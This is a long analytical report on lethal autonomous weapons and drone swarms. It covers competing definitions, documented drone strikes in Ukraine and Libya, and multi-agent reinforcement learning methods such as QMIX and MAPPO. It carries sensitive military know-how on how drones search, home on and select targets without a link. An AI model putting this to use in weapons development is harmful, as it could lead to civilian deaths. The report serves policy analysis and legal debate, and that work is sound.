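# Lethal autonomous weapons and learning-controlled swarms: arms-race hazards and the role of human supervisors

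## Autonomous weapons, swarms and the steps of an engagement

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats usually call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. They include guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, munitions that circle over an area until an enemy radar switches on, and small armed drones whose software picks out vehicles in a camera image. Armed forces have used some autonomous weapons for decades, mostly against other machines and with an operator watching.

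Armed forces now want to use such weapons in swarms, groups of machines that coordinate with one another. They also want part of a swarm's behaviour to come from machine learning instead of hand-written rules. Both changes affect how much the person launching an attack can know about what it will hit. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about that knowledge and about which parts of an attack people should handle themselves.

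### The steps of an engagement

A strike is the visible part of a longer sequence: searching for a target, identifying it, tracking it, deciding whether to attack, striking and checking the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain or, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), the "detect-to-engage" sequence. A more neutral name is the engagement process.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, describes the routine NATO follows before the search begins. Political guidance limits the kinds of target that staffs may consider. Analysts then locate and describe candidates, test the intelligence behind them, confirm that each is a lawful military objective and rank the ones that pass. For targets that turn up during an operation, staffs do the same work in minutes.

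Searching used to be the job of lookouts, pilots and radar operators, and later of analysts watching hours of drone video. Software can now steer the aircraft through its search pattern and screen the images, so a person looks only at what the software flags.

Identifying means establishing what the detected object is. A human observer compares it with what they know of enemy equipment, the terrain and the people who live there. Software compares a sensor reading with a stored target profile, such as a radar signature or the shape of a vehicle, and computes how well the two match. People still do part of this step before launch, when they choose the category of target, build the profile and set how close a match has to be. But they cannot confirm in advance that the object the sensor later detects belongs to that category. Sari gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher. A lawyer can determine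 before launch that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not whether the object a sensor detects is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

Tracking means following the same object while it or the weapon moves. This once required a gunner to keep a sight on the target, but homing missiles have long done it automatically. Tracking is still difficult when a vehicle passes behind trees and a similar one comes out.

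The deciding step requires someone to judge whether the object is a lawful target, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, whether to wait, and which weapon to use. Software can rank possible targets, time a shot, and apply a fixed rule, such as attacking anything inside a set area that matches the target profile closely enough. But Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

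A person once aimed and fired the weapon, and sometimes steered it all the way. Guidance software now commonly controls the final approach to the target. To check the result, militaries have had to send an observer or aircraft back. Today a second drone can film the site, and software can compare images from before and after the strike. The result of that comparison may start the engagement sequence again.

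According to CNAS, the US military automated these functions over time and eventually fielded weapons that combined them all. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on which steps the software performs and whether a person still acts between any two of them.

### Where the definitions differ

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not, so an officer who sends a munition to find any tank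 of a given model has not selected the target. An officer who sends it against a particular column on a particular road has selected the target, even if the munition's software chooses which tank to hit.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, works from the same core idea. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, sensor readings that fit a generalised target profile trigger the strike. In a later paper, the ICRC (2026) concludes that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

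The two definitions treat anti-vehicle mines differently. A soldier arms the mine and leaves, and weeks later the weight of a passing vehicle sets it off. The ICRC considers this an autonomous weapon, though an unsophisticated one, because its definition does not require AI. The US directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, excludes mines from its scope, although they seem to fit its definition. This difference affects which history each side can cite. If mines are included, autonomous weapons have already had what the ICRC calls "unacceptable humanitarian consequences", and states have already written treaties in response. Otherwise, the record consists largely of defensive systems that shoot at missiles under an operator's supervision.

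States did not agree on a shared characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons until 4 September 2026, when a group of government experts adopted one by consensus under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on these weapons. The convention has 128 states parties, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The text covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system (Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

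The UN wording keeps the American distinction between a formation and a class. In a United Nations transcript of the session before adoption, the group's chair explains that humans make the choice when the attackers have identified a formation, but not when the system picks objects within a class. The chair also stresses that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The American category of semi-autonomous weapon, however, rests on intent. It includes homing missiles that might pursue any tank in view, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen tanks are in view. A capability test leaves more room to dispute how such a missile should be classified.

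### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms classifies weapons by what a person does during an attack. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop attacks under way. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises attacks after launch.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, points out that the American categories also follow the operator's role, not the sophistication of the technology. The two vocabularies match only loosely. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, roughly pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so an "autonomous" weapon in American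 usage may well have someone watching it.

The labels describe a single step of an engagement better than a whole weapon. A drone might search a valley on its own, mark a vehicle, send a picture to an operator, wait for approval and then home in after the radio link has gone. Nobody approves its moves during the search. The operator is in the loop for the decision to strike but out of it in the last seconds, and could not call off the strike if a bus pulled up alongside the vehicle. Neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC would class this drone as autonomous, because a person chose the vehicle. Its maker could truthfully advertise a human in the loop, even though the final approach is unsupervised.

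The human role also depends on the weapon's settings, since the same ship-defence gun may wait for an operator's approval in one mode and fire by itself in another. A person on the loop needs time and a working link to intervene, so an operator who has two seconds to veto an attack, or whose radio is jammed, is effectively out of the loop.

### Older automatic weapons

Autonomous weapons predate the use of AI. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, lists weapons that for decades have been able to select and engage targets, under defined conditions, without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. They include the Phalanx gun on warships, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, and Harpy-class munitions.

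A gun such as Phalanx defends a ship against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. Its radar searches the sky around the ship, and its software checks whether a contact's speed and course match those of an incoming threat. The gun then tracks the target and fires while an operator stands by to stop it. A few measurements are enough to identify a missile without recognising it by sight, because few harmless objects near a warship fly like one.

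The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. A crew can launch it towards an area without knowing where any radar is. It detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People determine beforehand that active hostile radars are lawful targets and assemble the library, while the weapon selects which radar to attack, out of sight of the crew that launched it.

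Limits on use have done much to keep such weapons safe. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally aim autonomous weapons only at objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons where no civilians are present, or put up barriers to keep civilians away, and they supervise almost all of them in real time. The ICRC warns that these limits may erode as forces bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

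The combination of learned recognition, cheap drones and coordinating software is new. Learned recognition lets a weapon search for objects that are not transmitting, such as a parked truck. Small drones built from commercial parts are cheap enough to lose, so a force can launch more of them than it has pilots to fly and use software to coordinate them.

### Learned perception and learned control

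Machine learning can be used in two parts of a weapon. One is perception, which turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, for example by labeling one shape a truck and another a tank. Engineers commonly train it by supervised learning, in which the training data supply the correct label for each input (Colijn and Podar, 2025, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a recognition mode of this general kind. Its software learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and compares them with the view from the bomb's camera. The difficulty, according to the Lieber Institute article, is that the software matches proxy features, the outlines and textures that usually go with a military vehicle, whereas the legal question is what the object is and what it is for.

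In the control step, the system uses the description to choose where to fly, whether to keep watching and whether to attack. In machine learning, the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions is called a policy. Programmers can write the policy by hand (for example, "dive on a match"), or the system can learn it through trial and error with a numerical reward, which is called reinforcement learning.

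A weapon can combine learned perception with hand-written control, and the two parts fail in different ways. In a perception error, the weapon might mistake an ice-cream van for a launcher. A control error can happen even when the identification is correct, as when a drone recognises a truck but leaves its assigned area to chase it. The two parts also need different tests. Engineers can score a recogniser on labelled pictures it was not trained on. They have to run a learned policy to test it, because each action changes what the machine observes next, and a small early difference can lead to a quite different flight.

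Colijn and Podar want regulators to concentrate on the classification algorithm because, they argue, every kind of machine learning sorts things into categories. This focus seems too narrow. In one of their hypothetical cases, a system tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire starts attacking building sites and fireworks. Better sound recognition might help a little, but the main fault is in what the system was rewarded for, and a regulator who examined only the classifier could miss it.

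### Swarms and masses

In a swarm, the machines adjust to one another. If one drone searches the north of a field, its neighbours search the rest, and if it crashes they cover its area. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are a mass rather than a swarm. So are a hundred autonomous drones that exchange no information, and several of them may attack the same vehicle while missing another. A drone light show is usually not a swarm either, because each aircraft flies a path that a computer worked out beforehand. Coordination alone doesn't make a weapon autonomous, since a swarm could fly and search as a group and still leave every attack to a person.

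One central computer can coordinate a swarm, from the ground or from aboard one of the aircraft, by gathering what all the machines observe and giving each its task. It can plan for the whole group, and a person can inspect or halt the plan in one place. However, every machine needs a link to the computer, so coordination fails if the enemy jams the links or destroys the computer.

In distributed coordination, each machine follows its own policy, using data from its own sensors and its neighbours' transmissions. Machines dividing up a search area, for example, might each broadcast their distance from an unsearched patch, and the nearest takes it. Because no machine holds the full plan, the group can carry on after losses, but nobody can learn the plan by inspecting one machine. Designers can combine central and distributed coordination by having a person or a central computer set the area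 and the task while the machines work out the details among themselves.

A swarm may also spread the steps of an engagement over several machines, with one finding a vehicle, a second confirming what it is and a third striking it. EJIL: Talk! describes networks of sensors, deciders and effectors in which these roles can change with the circumstances, so the combination that counts as the weapon under the UN wording "cannot necessarily be determined in advance". An operator who wants to stop one attack then has to know which machine is about to strike and which other machine's sensor reading triggered the strike.

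## What autonomous drones have done in war

Most of what the public knows about autonomous drones in combat comes from the war in Ukraine, and much of it comes from interested parties, such as manufacturers describing their own products and Ukrainian investigators describing Russian wreckage. Hardly anyone outside the two armies has watched a drone select a target. Still, the accounts of several cases are detailed enough to distinguish what the software did from what a person decided before launch.

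### Homing on a target that a person chose

Russia and Ukraine have automated the final approach more widely than any other step of a drone attack. A pilot selects a target in the drone's camera image, and the software locks on to that part of the image. The drone then steers itself to the target, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how common autonomous homing has become on the Russian side. One example is the Molniya, a small winged drone of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages and the state then put into mass production. Every mass-produced version has basic homing software, which follows a moving patch that stands out from its background but cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. Russian forces reportedly launched about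 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancet.

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian units strike targets with more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision, and the ministry wants every drone at the front to have such software. Pilots steer first-person-view drones through a live video feed. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, estimates that AI has raised these drones' strike accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%.

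The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years still called the technology "raw" in May 2025. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away. Footage published in January 2024 shows a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris. A figure like Kirichenko's 80% depends on whether it includes drones that crews lost before the software could lock on.

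Outsiders often cannot tell whether software or a pilot steered a drone in the last few seconds of an attack. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, says one hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, which might suggest autonomous homing, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the video looked more like a person's steering. A Lancet operator has described an AI feature he can switch on for the final approach, which "takes over and does the job". In either case a person had already chosen the target, so the Lancet would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

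### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In a March 2021 report to the Security Council, the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya made the first widely reported claim that drones had hunted people without an operator. The claim concerned fighting in 2020, when forces of the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and loitering munitions had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. It said these included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and is made by the Turkish company STM. It added that the users had programmed these autonomous weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

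If that is right, the Kargu-2 performed every step from the search to the strike. But the panel published no flight log or video of such an attack, and it attributed no particular death to one. A wreck can show that the drone was in Libya, but not which mode the crew had selected. STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. The company has an interest in saying so, but nobody has produced a record of an attack that contradicts him. The evidence shows that a drone advertised with autonomous functions flew in a war, but it does not establish whether anyone used those functions to kill.

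### Ten drones without a link

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test of autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, apparently around the middle of 2024. According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front, then switched to searching for targets and attacking them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that there were ten drones and that the search mode was known as "Terminator". "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The crew had no video from the drones and no connection to them.

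People chose the area and the launch time, and software handled the search, identification, decision and strike. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and, according to Kokhanovskyy, found that the ten autonomous drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

That inspection is the only evidence of the deaths. Nobody watched the attacks, and a soldier may have died of something else on a heavily contested stretch of front. A Ukrainian military unit ran the test, and Kokhanovskyy was not there. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the account and that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to check. A drone maker might gain from advertising a lethal product, but he has less to gain from describing a test that seems to break his own government's policy, which makes the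 account somewhat more believable.

Kokhanovskyy said that the people who ran the test never used the method more widely, which suggests that it did not impress them. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Ars Technica article, points to the likely reasons: drones that attack anything in an area may hit friendly troops or civilians, and nobody knows whether the drones in the test chose targets as well as pilots would have. The ten drones probably operated separately, since nothing in Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that they exchanged information, although Mako calls them a small swarm.

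Ukraine's policy on such weapons is unclear. Tom's Hardware reports a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, and says officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax it. Mako reports a broader ban on any use of AI in the final stage of an interception. That cannot be literally true, because the Ukrainian government's online arms marketplace offers automatic terminal guidance. The narrower ban also fits better with a Ukrainian commander's statement in June 2026 that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions.

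Ukraine has nevertheless continued testing. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had recently dismissed as defence minister, described a newer drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had used it in test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

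### The V2U and its missing modem

The evidence for autonomy in Russia's V2U drone comes from wreckage. Ukrainian forces have recovered enough V2Us to compare earlier and later models. The attack version is a loitering munition with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres.

Bondar's argument that the V2U drone is autonomous starts with the removal of its modem. V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could have stayed in contact. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could steer them or call them off after launch.

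The V2U's lack of a modem does not prove that the drone selects its own targets, because a missile flying to stored coordinates needs no operator either. The other evidence is the drone's equipment, which includes a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial computer small enough for a drone and powerful enough to run image recognition. The V2U also reportedly has a neural network trained to detect objects. It can navigate by the terrain below without satellite signals, search an area and pick out something to attack.

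Bondar writes that the network recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This seems inconsistent with her naming the network as YOLOv5, since networks of that family assign a category to each object they detect. The Institute for the Study of War describes what appears to be the same drone, but says it classifies targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. If the drone classifies objects, the people launching it can set it to ignore buses, though it may not do so reliably. They cannot do this if it reacts only to contrast and motion.

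In the most alarming V2U incident, in May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar, who cites the report, takes this as a sign that the drones select targets and make decisions as a group. But a person could have ordered the attack, because V2Us recovered in June and July still had a way to communicate, and the wrecks without modems date from five months after the incident. Those wrecks are better evidence of autonomy than the incident is, and Bondar is suitably cautious in concluding that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat.

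### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, south-eastern Ukraine. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack for The New York Times from interviews with drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

The operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. It flew in a group of about six, none transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation with some added reporting. To stay on course, the drone could match landmarks against terrain images stored on its onboard computer. Near the station, the software took over choosing the target. Its makers had trained it to recognise certain kinds of object, and here it was most likely looking for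 propane tanks.

The drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded. The shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Investigators who examined debris from this attack and others in the city found Jetson Orin computers and no antennas. Ukrainian officials said the data on the computer were not encrypted, so they could examine the stored terrain images and the code that showed which kinds of target the drone would recognise and attack. This evidence is stronger than any published for the earlier cases because it covers the software as well as the hardware.

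Only part of the Ukrainian officials' account has been independently confirmed. Reporters saw debris from two similar drones that had not exploded and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The only public source for what that drone's computer contained is Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Their account fits other finds. Ukrainians had recovered similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before 6 July, and they say Russia began its tests over the city in May.

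It is debatable whether this drone meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The operators chose a specific place, so the station was arguably the selected target and the software only picked an aim point on it. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, lends this reading some support when he calls the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". But the drone was looking for a class of object, and nobody had picked out the tank it would have struck. The UN's capability test would cover this drone more readily.

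The drone crashed because it could not clear a building, so the deaths do not show that its software mistook people for targets. Its recognition may have worked well up to that point. If the attack had gone as planned, the drone would have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station in a city. Much of the danger to civilians therefore came from the operators' choice of target. According to local air defence officials, Russia has been aiming these test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. A pilot watching the video could have turned the drone away on seeing people, though Russian pilots may not have had orders to do so.

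Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in her April report. Both statements can be true if the earlier victims survived, or if the evidence about them was weaker.

The drones in Zaporizhzhia were Molniyas, the cheap model that Bondar described in April as following whatever its pilot locked on to. A given Molniya may now need a pilot to choose its target or may have no way to receive a pilot's commands, so observers can no longer infer from the model how much of the engagement is automatic.

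### Drones that work in groups

Ukraine's best-documented swarms use software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, which The Wall Street Journal described in September 2025. One officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times. He normally flies three drones together. Other units have flown as many as eight, and the company has tested 25 at once, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

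In a typical attack on a trench, one drone scouts and two carry bombs. The scout finds the position and maps a route for the others. The bombers then coordinate with each other which one drops its load and when. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that the bombers are large quadcopters, each able to drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line. Early on, the drones overloaded their network by sending one another too much information.

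Ukrainska Pravda reports a crew of three (a planner, a navigator and an operator), where a conventional operation would need nine people. With the usual three drones, that is still one person per aircraft. The saving is much larger if the same crew can handle eight drones.

People still decide where the drones search and whether they attack. Swarmer says that a human must authorise every strike, but how the authorisation works is less clear. According to the Journal's text in To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, an operator gives the drones a zone to search "and the command to engage when it is spotted". If the operator gives the command only after a sighting and a look at the picture, a human is in the loop. If the command goes out with the search zone, the drones select the target themselves and the weapon is autonomous by most definitions. Swarmer's chief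 executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said, "You set the target and the drones do the rest." That suggests the first arrangement, but a press interview is weak evidence for such a fine distinction.

Among Russian drones, the V2U comes closest to operating as a swarm. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in spring 2025 Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 drones a day, apparently V2Us, in groups of two to six. Their wings had different colours, and Bondar thinks each drone may use its camera to recognise its neighbours by these markings, which would let the group coordinate without radio. Six or seven fly at different heights so that they can see one another, and when air defences shoot one down, the rest take evasive action and regroup.

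She presents the visual link as an inference, and some of what observers have seen has a simpler explanation. Drones with identical software that see the same scene will tend to react the same way at the same time, so several could circle over one group of vehicles without taking account of each other. Regrouping after a loss is harder to explain this way, because each drone would have to find its neighbours again.

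Russia's more ambitious plans for swarms have produced little. From 2021 the Kronshtadt company promoted a large drone that would command up to ten small ones and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2023 it announced that it would develop swarm-control software with another manufacturer, and a year later it exhibited a modified airframe with no sign that the system was ready for use. Members of the Ukrainian military who spoke to CSIS could not confirm that Russia had used such a swarm against them. Bondar considers this strong evidence that no such swarm has moved beyond the concept stage, because Russia has been quick to try half-finished weapons in combat.

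Claims of swarm attacks also come from outside Ukraine. Straight Arrow News mentions a 2021 strike in Gaza that Israel reported as a swarm attack. Mako mentions AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war, which is different from a swarm attack. He writes that under current American practice, software may help find, identify or rank targets, while a person makes the final decision to attack.

Some of what companies present as swarming is a group of drones homing in on points that a person has chosen. In August 2026 a Bloomberg reporter watched the American company Auterion send five quadcopters against an old British tank on a Maryland farm, as InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes. One operator marked five points on the tank in the lead drone's camera image and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another with chalk charges.

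### Has the AI revolution arrived?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was yet using AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. Ten months later Bondar wrote that fully autonomous weapons had emerged on the battlefield. The two studies disagree less than they appear to.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they define AI differently. The institute classes lock-on homing as machine learning but not AI, because the drone cannot tell one target from another. Bondar counts it as AI, so the thousands of Molniyas with basic homing support her view that the battlefield has changed, but would hardly have altered the institute's view. Bondar also asks whether a fully autonomous drone exists in combat, whereas the institute asked whether such drones were common. The institute had itself described the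 drones with coloured wings that needed no approval to strike, but treated them as a trial.

That trial's thirty to fifty launches a day come to between 900 and 1,500 a month, at least twice the number of Lancets that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025. It is unclear from the launch figure how many of the drones were selecting their own targets, and some probably still had modems. But the trial was already large enough that the distinction between a test and use at scale is less clear than the institute's summary implies.

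Later events have tended to support Bondar's view. By January 2026 forces at the front were increasingly using drones that finish an attack without a pilot, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026). The V2U no longer had a modem, and by the summer Molniyas without antennas were hitting Zaporizhzhia. Even so, Bondar says Russia has achieved independence in narrow tasks, not comprehensive autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration for Ukraine and finds that human oversight remains critical in decisions to engage. The institute's judgement no longer fits the evidence on homing, but it may still hold for drones that choose their own targets, at least in Ukraine, where Fedorov said as late as July 2026 that such a weapon was not in mass production.

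### Learned recognition and learned swarm control

Both sides use software trained to recognise targets. Ukraine's government marketplace offers it to front-line units, and Russia's V2U reportedly runs a trained detection network. Ukraine says the computers from Zaporizhzhia held a set of target types that the drone had learned to recognise.

There is much less evidence that any army has fielded learned swarm control, in which drones spread out, follow one another or share targets according to a policy produced by training. Press reports describe Swarmer's coordination as AI, but hand-written rules could make two bombers take turns over a trench. Such rules could also produce the V2U's formation flying. Bondar compares it to the flocking of migratory birds, which computer animators have imitated since the 1980s with a few fixed rules about keeping close to neighbours without colliding.

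Learned control may be in use without outsiders knowing. Both armies have reasons to hide it, and observers on the ground can't always tell a trained policy from a hand-written one, so investigators would have to find the policy in the drone's software. The Ukrainian officials who examined the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia have publicly described terrain images and target types, but they haven't mentioned any instructions for flying the six drones as a group.

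## How a swarm can learn to act together

Most published research on learned coordination comes from video games and robotics. The field is called multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents, such as robots or game characters, learn how to act by trial and error in the same environment. A military swarm that learned to coordinate would probably rely on similar methods and share their weaknesses.

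### Hand-written rules

Engineers can coordinate robots without any learning. In a typical flocking program, each robot keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their average speed and direction, and steers towards the middle of the group. No robot needs information about the whole flock, so local rules can work for very large groups. In 2014 Harvard researchers used local rules to make 1,024 small robots arrange themselves into shapes.

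Flocking keeps a group together but does not divide up its work. Engineers often divide the work with an auction, in which the robots bid for each task and the nearest usually wins. Suppose robot 1 is 2 km from site A and 3 km from site B, while robot 2 is 3 km from A and 8 km from B. If they auction A first, robot 1 wins it and robot 2 has to go to B, so they travel 10 km in total. With the opposite assignment, they would have traveled 6 km.

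Designers who notice this flaw can fix it by letting robots bid on combinations of tasks. Robots that learn might find the better assignment without the designers' help. They practise in a simulator that gives a reward for, say, reaching both sites quickly, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward, including teamwork that no designer thought of. However, people can no longer read the rules the robots follow. An engineer can look at an auction program and predict that the nearest robot will take the task, whereas a trained policy is usually a neural network of thousands or millions of numbers.

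### The formal problem

Researchers usually describe cooperative learning as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sets out its parts. An example of such a process is several robots searching a building for a lost child.

- A state is a complete description of the situation, including the position of every robot and of the child.
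- Each robot has a set of possible actions, such as moving north or staying put. One action from each robot makes a joint action.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the joint action.
- Each robot receives a local observation, such as its own camera image, which reveals only part of the state.
- A reward function gives the whole team one number at each step, such as 1 for finding the child and 0 otherwise.
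- A time limit ends the search, or a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

The solution is a joint policy, meaning one local policy for each robot. A local policy maps everything the robot has observed and done so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. The best joint policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

Memory matters because a corridor looks the same before and after a robot has searched the rooms along it. Amato notes that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history.

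The difficulty grows quickly with the number of robots. If each robot has five possible moves, every added robot multiplies the number of joint actions by five. Three robots have 125 joint actions, ten have about 9.8 million and twenty have about 95 trillion. A controller that compared every combination before each move would soon run out of time.

The number of possible policies grows even faster, because a policy has to specify an action for every history. For example, two robots might each have two possible actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, each robot may have to act on any of seven observation histories (one at the start, two after one observation and four after two). Each robot therefore has 2⁷, or 128, possible policies, which makes 16,384 pairs of policies. Over five steps there are 31 histories and about 4.6 billion billion pairs. For most realistic problems,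 researchers therefore use learning to find a good joint policy rather than the best one.

### Training with full information, acting on local information

One way to train a team is to treat it as a single agent with many bodies. AlphaStar, the program that reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II, controls all its units this way. Real robots coordinated this way would need working communication links to a central controller.

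At the other extreme, each robot can learn separately and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This needs no central computer, but the environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too. For example, a robot that has learned to leave the east wing to its neighbour will do badly once the neighbour learns to go west.

The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant cooperative approach. During training, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every robot's actions, which a simulator already has. Once deployed, each robot acts only on its own observations and any messages the designers allow.

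In *QMIX* (2018), Rashid and colleagues train a team to act together by learning scores for actions. Reinforcement learning often relies on Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward that will follow from an action. A team has a Q-value for every combination of its robots' actions, and there are far too many combinations to compare. An earlier method, value decomposition networks, approximates the team's value as the sum of one score per robot. If robot 1 scores north at 3 and south at 1, and robot 2 scores north at 2 and south at 4, the best total is 7, with robot 1 going north and robot 2 going south. Each robot can find its part of the best combination by choosing its own highest score. Ten robots with five moves each then have to compare 50 scores instead of 9.8 million combinations.

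A sum is too simple for many tasks, since it cannot represent that a second robot in the same room adds little. QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, in which raising a robot's score can never lower the team's value. The designers ensure this by allowing no negative weights on the scores. Each robot's ranking of its own actions then holds whatever the others do, so when each robot picks its highest-scoring action, the result is the joint action with the highest estimated team value. Other networks set the mixing weights from the full state, so the same score can count for more in one situation than in another. After training, the engineers discard the mixing network, and each robot keeps only the network that scores its own actions.

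QMIX's condition rules out some kinds of teamwork. Suppose two robots have to enter a building by different doors. Robot 1 should go left if robot 2 goes right, and right if robot 2 goes left, so it has no fixed ranking of the doors. QMIX can still settle on one arrangement, but it then undervalues the reverse one. Amato expects it to fail where the best action depends on what teammates do at the same moment. Robots that run copies of the same network would also choose the same door if they had the same observation. A longer paper on QMIX, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), solves this by including an identification number in each robot's input.

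MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policies directly. Each robot's policy network gives a probability for every action. A separate network, the critic, estimates the team's expected reward from its current situation, and during training it can use information that no single robot has. Training makes the team's actions more likely if they lead to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if they lead to less.

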